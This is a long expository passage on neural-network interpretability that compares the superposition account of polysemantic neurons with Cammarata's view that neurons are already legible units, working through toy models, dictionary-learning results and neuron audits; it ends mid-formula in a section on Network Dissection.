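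Singh used this kind of reasoning to sort nine optimisers, some of which also use past gradients, into two groups. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam, a version of Adam with one step size for all weights, are rotation-equivariant. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor are not. Singh then used each optimiser to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. The true matrix had rank 3, meaning that all its rows were combinations of three patterns. With each optimiser at its best learning rate, every run in the first group was more accurate than every run in the second, with errors of at most 0.313 compared with at least 0.337.

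The separation was less clear on larger matrices, where signum sometimes did very well and Shampoo often did badly. Dependence on the axes explained only part of Adam's disadvantage. Adam's average error was 0.570, and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. A version of Adam that shared step sizes within each row of U and V, which makes it equivariant, had an error of 0.461. Singh therefore attributes about 30% of the gap to the broken symmetry, and the rest to Adam's use of different step sizes for different rows.

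Attention heads have the same symmetry in their query and key weights. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights. With SGD or scalar-Adam, the two transformers in each pair kept computing the same function, apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they diverged on the first step, and the products of their query and key weights ended up differing by 56%.

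Singh's experiments show that the choice of axes can affect what Adam learns, but they do not show that the resulting coordinates have recognisable meanings. The other optimiser studies do not show this either, because they measured the sizes of activations rather than what neurons respond to. For MLP neurons, the activation function already singles out the axes, and Bird found activity gathering along such axes in networks trained without Adam. Adam may strengthen the effect, but testing this would require comparing what neurons respond to in models trained with different optimisers.

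### How two features can land on one neuron by chance

Before training, random weights make some neurons respond slightly more strongly than others to any given feature. If training strengthens the largest of these responses and removes the rest, only the neuron that started with the largest response ends up representing the feature. But the same neuron may start with the largest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that a neuron can end up representing both, even when the network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

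If there are n features and m neurons, two given features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m.

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5.

Lecomte and colleagues studied the process in a small autoencoder. Each input x contains exactly one of the n features, and the network's output is ReLU(WWᵀx), where the row Wᵢ holds the weights between feature i and the m hidden units. The hidden units have no activation function, so their axes are special only because the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute activations. Without this penalty, rotating all the rows of W together would leave the loss unchanged.

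When interference from other features is weak, the size of each nonzero weight changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the row. The first term strengthens large weights more than small ones, while the penalty pulls all of them down equally. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.5 to two units, and λ is 0.156. The squared length is 0.74, so the first term is 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.182 for the larger weight and 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13 for the smaller one. After subtracting 0.156, the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks, and this continues until only the larger one is left.

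A weaker penalty slows this process down but doesn't prevent it. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that each feature settles on a single unit after a training time of roughly 1/λ. They later identified random noise in the neurons as another possible cause of incidental polysemanticity, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*

The outcome of a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. If dogs have a weight of 1 to the shared unit and aeroplanes have a weight of −1, a dog gives the unit an activation of 1. The outputs are then 1 for "dog" and −1 for "aeroplane", and the final ReLU turns the −1 into zero. An aeroplane gives an activation of −1, which reverses the outputs. The network makes no mistakes, so training does not separate the two features. If both weights are positive, each feature also triggers the other's output, and the resulting error pushes at least one of them off the unit.

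Since the signs are opposite about half the time, Lecomte and colleagues expected around n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. They trained networks with n = 256 features and m between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest. The results followed this trend, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. The weights ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1, so every feature lay along a neuron axis, though some axes carried two features.

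Adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove polysemanticity that arises by chance, because doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of polysemantic ones. A network with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons before the formula predicted fewer than one polysemantic neuron. If neurons instead mix features because the layer has too few neurons, giving it as many neurons as features could solve the problem.

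The result depends heavily on the assumption that features rarely occur together in the training data. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared in the same input, their contributions to the shared unit would cancel (1 − 1 = 0), and the network would detect neither. A reader of the original post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption mattered, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

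The arrangement also needs a neuron that can take negative values, which rules out ReLU neurons but not gated ones. Developers rarely train networks with a penalty on absolute activations. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that activation functions or normalisation might produce similar competition between neurons, and that a later layer might use context to distinguish two features with the same sign.

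It is therefore unclear how many polysemantic neurons in large networks arise this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a neuron's responses to several features aren't enough to show why it mixes them. To separate two features that share a neuron by chance, Lecomte and colleagues propose copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. The network would initially compute almost the same function, but each copy might then specialise in one of the two features.

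## The view that concepts are directions and neurons mix them

On the superposition view, features share neurons because a network with more useful features than neurons makes better predictions when the features overlap. Training should therefore keep them mixed. Concepts are then directions in activation space, and most of these directions don't lie along a neuron's axis. By contrast, if two features share a neuron only by chance and the network has neurons to spare, separating them wouldn't make its predictions worse.

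### Why rare features can share

The argument depends on most features being rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people who probably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron used for only one such person would almost always be inactive. If two such people appear independently, they appear together less than once in a trillion tokens, so using one neuron for both causes very few mistakes.

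Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a small model that squeezes n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature xᵢ has sparsity S, meaning it is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The column Wᵢ is the feature's direction in the hidden layer, and b contains the learned offsets. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the feature's importance.

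Suppose a model has two equally important features to store in one hidden number. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. The model can store one feature and drop the other, with W = (1, 0). The best constant output for the dropped feature is its average value, p/2, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or the model can store the two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Errors then occur only when both features are present, and the expected error is p²/3.

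| Chance that a feature is present | Error if one feature is ignored | Error if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7. When features are present only 5% of the time, it reduces the error about 19-fold.

The ReLU at the output is essential. For a similar model without it, the loss is roughly

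sum of Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first part of the loss falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap between them, positive or negative. Without the output ReLU, representing more features than the model has dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present, because the ReLU turns the negative outputs into zeros.

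The number of features a network can represent this way is limited because, although nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful, several features are usually present at once and their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that recovering n features, each present with probability p, requires a number of dimensions m at least proportional to n × p × ln(1/p). For a given p, the number of recoverable features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Making every feature ten times rarer, from 1 in 100 inputs to 1 in 1,000, raises the limit by a factor of about 6.7.

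### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained the model with five features of unequal importance and two hidden numbers. When the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

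Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1 and one feature is present at full strength, the outputs before the offset and the ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values but not the 0.31s. Directions about 1.2 long and offsets of −0.45 would remove those too, giving 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest. But the same feature at half strength would then give an output of 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained models fall between these two cases, with slightly negative offsets and directions slightly longer than 1.

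Which features overlap depends on how often they occur together. Features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never did tended to get opposite ones. If real networks behave similarly, the features that share a neuron should often be unrelated, which is why polysemantic neurons look odd to people.

However, the pentagon has no preferred angle, because the hidden layer has no activation function and rotating it leaves every output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had to rotate their solutions to a common orientation before comparing them. The model shows that training can pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, but it can't show how features relate to neurons, because its hidden layer has no privileged basis. It resembles a transformer's residual stream more than an MLP layer.

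### Adding ReLU to the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with h = ReLU(Wx). It had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was three-quarters as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each solution they show and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons do |
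|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | Three features share two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | Five features share three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | Six features share four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | Eight features share five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

One layer can contain both kinds of neuron, and mixing increases as features become rarer. The axes still matter in the mixed solutions, because features correspond to small sets of neurons rather than to arbitrary directions. In the last row, for example, the ten features match the ten possible pairs of five neurons.

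Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this variant. Copying features doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so training removes the ReLU's effect when possible. If the hidden layer has offsets, training adjusts them to keep every neuron's sum above zero, where ReLU changes nothing.

They therefore turned to computing the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. One feature normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the networks' 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features without sharing. When features were present at least 30% of the time, each neuron served one feature. At 10% a few neurons mixed features slightly, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. In between, the most important features tended to keep their own neurons while the less important features shared.

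Some neurons in these networks gave unequal weights to the features they shared. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and 0.5 for feature B, and output weights of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. When B is present at full strength, the neuron outputs 1 for B and only 0.25 for A. When A is present at full strength, it outputs 1 for A but 4 for B. A second neuron corrects this false output for B by strongly suppressing it whenever A is present, and the final ReLU removes any negative remainder. The network can therefore use mixed neurons to compute as well as to store features.

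Many mixed neurons also had one large weight and several small ones. Nearly all of each neuron's strongest activations came from one feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the neuron had a single meaning.

### Whether real layers run short of neurons

The argument applies only if a layer has more features to represent than neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs to save space more. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, for instance, the stream had 128 coordinates and the MLP layer had 512 neurons. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active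 components than neurons in the MLP layers.

Elhage and colleagues note that the argument assumes neurons are the scarce resource. If a network performed computation only for its active neurons, giving rare features their own neurons would add almost no computation. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this because they activate only some blocks of neurons for each token, so Elhage and colleagues expect them to have less superposition.

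Even a network without superposition can have polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common features, A to D, only one of which is present at a time. Each is followed by a different token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

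Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Many neurons were still polysemantic. This strengthens the case against interpreting neurons one by one, at least in models trained to predict tokens, but it also means that a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition.

### The evidence that moved researchers away from neurons

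According to Shone and Dunlap, researchers turned from neurons to learned features partly because single neurons fired on many unrelated inputs. Superposition is a simple explanation for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Close-ups of cats and cars seldom appear in the same picture, so the two concepts can share a neuron with little interference.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for similar sharing in language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons, and varied k to see how many neurons were needed to detect the feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

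Gurnee and colleagues found their best evidence of superposition in 21 compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. In the early layers, they found many neurons that responded to a compound but not to either word in other combinations. In a wider sample of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly. But when they added up the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security", the total was almost always higher for that phrase than for anything else, because few other phrases activated all three.

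In the middle layers, however, one neuron responded to French text, and another to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, and barely affected other text. Gurnee and colleagues believed each of these neurons had one meaning, but could not rule out rare additional ones.

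They also warn that needing several neurons to detect a feature doesn't prove superposition. An "athlete" feature might require several neurons because each represents a different sport. So their results are much clearer evidence of mixing in the early layers than throughout the network.

Automated explanations gave less encouraging results. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates a neuron. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description was scored by how well those predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

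Even the high-scoring explanations were less accurate than their scores suggested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether neurons responded to all and only the text that fitted their descriptions, and whether changing a neuron's activation had the effect its description implied. The most confident explanations still had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or none of the implied effect.

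A low score may reflect a bad explanation rather than a meaningless neuron. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and OpenAI noted that some neurons might represent single concepts that people have no words for. The method also didn't account for how neurons affect the model's output. Cammarata, who worked on the project, now argues that the field misread this kind of evidence.

Bricken and colleagues made the most influential comparison, using a one-layer transformer. One of them rated the interpretability of neurons and dictionary features from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which, using examples that ranged from weak to strong activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't even guess what it represented, while the median dictionary feature scored 12.

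One of those features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron matched this feature. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two features' activations.

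The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer model and measured how the features' directions related to the neurons. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. Nanda also reported that the neuron basis was still privileged, judging by kurtosis. So, as far as the dictionary's features can be trusted, a layer's axes can be special even though few features line up with single neurons.

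*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* also found an advantage for learned dictionaries, using OpenAI's scoring method to compare them with neurons and with directions found by two classical methods. Despite these results, neurons could still be better than arbitrary directions. Testing that requires comparing them with rotated axes. Bricken and colleagues' model also had only 512 neurons to represent everything it learned from 100 billion tokens, so according to the capacity argument, it should mix concepts far more than a large model would.

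### Problems with learned dictionaries

Dictionaries only approximate a layer's activations, whereas neurons describe them exactly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from their main dictionary, which had 4,096 features, the loss rose by 21% as much as it would with the whole layer set to zero, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, recovered 94.5%.

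Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. One had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical text. If the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to say which list contains the network's own units.

Bricken and colleagues reply that training the dictionary uses no information about how the features affect the model's predictions, yet those effects make sense. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing features to be active produced text that matched their interpretations. This is good evidence that the model uses some of these directions, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary has found all the directions the model uses or divided them correctly.

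A more troubling result is that features from networks with random weights can score about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of trained and random Pythia models. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. The trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

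The random networks probably scored well because they preserved information about the input word. Their features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, even in late layers, whereas the features of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens with depth. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled their transformer's weights and also found single-token features with their dictionary, but they couldn't make much sense of the other features.

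So dictionaries find different things in trained networks than in untrained ones, but the usual scores don't measure the difference. This weakens any comparison in which dictionaries beat neurons on automatic scores alone, since features that respond to single words are easy to explain whether or not the network has learned anything. It weakens the case for the Arabic feature less, because that case rests partly on what happens when researchers switch the feature on or off.

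Directions may not be reliable units either. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed vector meant to represent a concept, to its activations. If the concept is a direction, a larger multiple of the vector should express more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was producing text with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

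Ordinary neurons can produce this kind of behaviour. Suppose a later layer reads the strength s of a direction and computes

ReLU(ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2)).

The result is 1 when s = 2 and 0 when s ≤ 1 or s ≥ 3. Neurons with other offsets could respond to the same direction at other strengths, so each strength could trigger a different behaviour.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors by gradient descent, and the model may never produce anything like them on ordinary text. Hewitt answers that vectors from sparse autoencoders, or from averaging activations, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer the model better. The objection therefore needs a definition of naturalness that excludes the vectors Hewitt found.

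That answer is only partly convincing. The experiment shows how a model can respond to a direction, but not how it represents concepts when it processes text, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Still, the result means we can't assume without testing that a direction has the same meaning at every strength. Steering also often fails with more conventional vectors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that their effects varied widely across inputs and were often the opposite of what was intended.

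A neuron's axis is also a direction, so these results don't justify going back to neurons as the units of meaning. A neuron could represent one thing at low activation and another at high activation, just as positive and negative activations of a gated neuron can have different functions.

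## The view that neurons are the network's own units

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically, and helped produce the findings that turned the field away from neurons. Cammarata now thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion from those findings. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. In this view, a network's neurons and their connections are already its legible parts, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a second network to separate the concepts they represent.

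"Clean" here means that the network has a coherent organisation that people can read. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade report on the essay, points out that it does not mean each neuron does exactly one thing. Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things, but argues that those things are nearly always related.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls the proposed cause of these mixtures recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one concept and extends during training to neighbouring concepts, then to their neighbours. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated things.

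The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on. At the time, Cammarata had not watched neurons develop during training, but now reports seeing the same pattern in every case examined.

The learning rule that Alleman and colleagues used to compare ReLU with tanh suggests how this could happen. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, and each update adds a multiple of the input to its weights. Suppose a neuron has weights of (1, 0) on two properties of the text, the spelling "iy" and the topic of home repairs. The phrase "do it yourself" has the values (0, 1), so the neuron's sum is zero and it learns nothing. But "diy" has the values (1, 1) and activates it. If training adds 0.5 × (1, 1), the weights become (1.5, 0.5), and "do it yourself" now gives a sum of 0.5. A phrase with neither property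 would still give zero.

But a real neuron's random starting weights could also lead it to respond to unrelated things, as in Lecomte and colleagues' account of chance mixing. So the learning rule makes recursive generalization plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Features that rarely occur together, often unrelated | Concepts linked by a chain of similar ones |
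| When neurons are scarce | Neurons combine more unrelated features | Neurons cover coarser concepts |
| When neurons are plentiful | Features get their own neurons | Coarse concepts split into finer ones |

The first row matters most for interpretability. Under recursive generalization, knowing one thing a neuron responds to is a useful clue to what else it responds to. Under superposition, it helps little, because the network could have grouped its features in many almost equally good ways.

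### Two famous examples reconsidered

Cammarata now interprets the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts as a detector for a sharp V shape that opens outward. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another report on the essay, notes that fox faces and rising flames or jets of water also activate the neuron strongly, while rounded shapes suppress it. The flames and water support this interpretation better than the fox faces do, since a cat detector might also respond to a fox.

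Researchers may have missed the shape because they visualised neurons by adjusting an image's pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, and according to 雷峰网, the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

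The second example is a circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car detector in one layer appeared to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons in the next. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it.

For this to work, some later neuron has to detect the combination. Suppose a car activates three dog neurons at strength 1 each, while any dog activates only one of them. A later neuron that computes ReLU(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 2) would give 1 for the car and 0 for every dog. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 detects the combination this way. According to 雷峰网, the team traced signals through the circuit, cut connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera. These neurons feed both the car and the dog circuits. A car seen from the front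 would then activate them for the same reason as a dog facing the camera.

If this is right, the field loses its best-known example of superposition in a real network. It was the only such circuit that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published one. Some evidence from language models still needs an explanation, though. The early-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues added up three such neurons themselves but didn't show that the model does so, so this is not a second circuit of the kind Cammarata asks for. But superposition predicts responses to unrelated phrases, and nobody has shown a chain of similar concepts connecting these.

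### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that later became standard, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

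According to DeepTech深科技, the newer design is ConvNeXt, which has residual connections. These add a block's input x to its output, giving x + F(x), so information can bypass the block unchanged. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each layer has to re-encode everything that later layers will need. This could explain why its last layers were overloaded, but ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

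The comparison also doesn't rule out superposition, because two networks with the same number of weights can have different numbers of neurons. A standard ConvNeXt block has a hidden layer four times as wide as the vector that passes through it. If the retrained layer has more neurons than the old one, superposition would also predict less mixing.

Cammarata's experiments with network size are therefore more informative. The network was broadly legible at every size tested, across a 300-fold range. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

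In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so no information could bypass it. One of the ten neurons responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two responded to round shapes. Superposition seems to predict that each neuron would respond to a mix of unrelated features.

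A modified version of Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on/off neuron shows why a network might merge related things. Suppose sedans, vans, cats and dogs are equally common, and the network has to name which one is present. If the neuron turns on for two of the four, the average loss is ln 2 (about 0.69), whichever two they are. Now suppose the network also has to answer "vehicle or animal?" If the neuron turns on for sedans and vans, the second answer is always right and the total loss stays at 0.69. If it turns on for sedans and cats, the second answer is right only half the time and the total loss is 1.39.

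In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the features are independent and each output depends on only one of them, so there is no coarser concept for a neuron to cover. Real images do have such concepts, so there is good reason to doubt that the toy models predict what real networks do when they have fewer neurons than features.

Still, the ten-neuron result is weaker evidence about rare features. In the toy models, features that are nearly always present don't share neurons, and the least important are dropped. Curves and round shapes are common in photographs. Superposition should be most useful for rare features, such as those for the people who appear less than once in a million tokens, and squeezing a vision layer can't test that case.

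InceptionV1 itself also provides contrary evidence. Its early layers contain neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle, with gaps between the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoder features that fill these gaps, and others that split polysemantic neurons into narrower parts. The gap-filling features suggest that a layer can represent things that have no neuron of their own, even where its neurons are easy to interpret. They still fit Cammarata's claim that mixtures are not arbitrary, because a curve at an in-between angle is closely related to its neighbours. Cammarata, however, reports that sparse autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

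### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated neurons. The audit counts each neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, separately. Cammarata estimates the shares as follows:

| What the pole responds to | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
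| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Dense models and mixture-of-experts models gave roughly similar results, as did models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Counting poles is reasonable if later layers can distinguish the signs, but it doesn't show that each axis represents a single concept.

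The result also depends on the audit's cutoff for weak activations. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If its largest activation were 10, counting only activations above 5 might leave only the Titanic, while counting the top 3% of tokens might include activations as low as 1 and bring in the steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things and rarely makes a neuron unintelligible.

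Mistakes can also lower the figure. The audit tool listed several unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but inspection showed that the neuron was often active where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata studied small samples more closely and found that, judging by strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

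It is also unclear what counts as one job. Two versions of an idiom in different languages could be one job or two. Cammarata thinks little depends on the exact percentage and included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project could explain by its most generous measure, because the two studies used different models, tools and criteria. Other recent work partly supports the audit. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, found that most neurons have one dominant function but describe some as genuinely polysemantic.

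### How to tell a related mixture from an arbitrary one

Cammarata's case is weakest in its use of the word "related", because a person or an AI agent with enough imagination can connect almost any two things. 雷峰网 illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and expands to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If links this loose count as relations, it is hard to think of a mixture that would be arbitrary.

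One remedy is to track what a neuron responds to during training, as Cammarata did. If it responds to "diy" before "do it yourself", the chain linking them is more than a story made up afterwards. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed the least legible neurons, and saw them come to respond to related concepts as well. A stricter test would give raters some artificial neurons made by combining randomly chosen concepts, without telling them which were artificial, and count how often they found a plausible chain for these.

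Cammarata's team also tested whether descriptions of neurons predict new activations. One AI agent described a neuron, and a second agent wrote text to activate it after seeing only the description. In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the new examples strongly activated the neuron, compared with 11% of similar-looking counterexamples. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but it doesn't show that a neuron's functions are related, because a description such as "cat faces and the fronts of cars" could pass the same test.

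Critics have mostly disputed how much the essay achieves. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the internal workings of leading models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

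Hilton's objection and the 90% figure can both be right. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them together produce an answer, and Cammarata acknowledges that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. A defender of superposition can also argue most strongly on this point. In Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks, an audit of strong activations would assign one main feature to each neuron with one large weight, although the networks also used those neurons to represent other features.

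inneratom-ai found that larger models need more active neurons per token to preserve their predictions, and plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly. Cammarata's audit doesn't examine the residual stream, where Linsefors expects features to overlap.

Even if Cammarata is right, recursive generalization explains how a neuron's meaning broadens, but not why a single neuron came to represent the first concept. A direction spread over three neurons could broaden in the same way, from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". The hypothesis needs another mechanism to explain that first step, possibly a ReLU neuron's tendency to learn more from inputs that already activate it.

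## Whether neuron axes are easier to interpret than rotated ones

Cammarata's audit found one main job for most neuron poles, but an audit of neurons alone can't show that neurons are special, because other directions through the same layer might be just as easy to interpret. Researchers can test this by multiplying a layer's activation vectors z by a random rotation matrix Q, then judging the new axes in the same way as the old ones. As in the fur-and-grass layer, any weighted sum of the original activations can still be computed from the rotated ones. If the neurons are easier to interpret than the rotated axes, the difference must therefore come from the choice of axes.

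### Opposite results in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions and saw no difference in how interpretable they were. They found the images outside the training set that activated each neuron most, then did the same for random directions v, ranking the images by z · v. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a rounded lower stroke, such as 0, 5 and 6, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They saw similarly clear patterns for neurons and random directions in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole activation space rather than in individual units.

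Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion using a numerical score. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each neuron, the researchers marked the parts of the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this area with each concept:

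score = (pixels in both the marked area and the concept) / (pixels in either).

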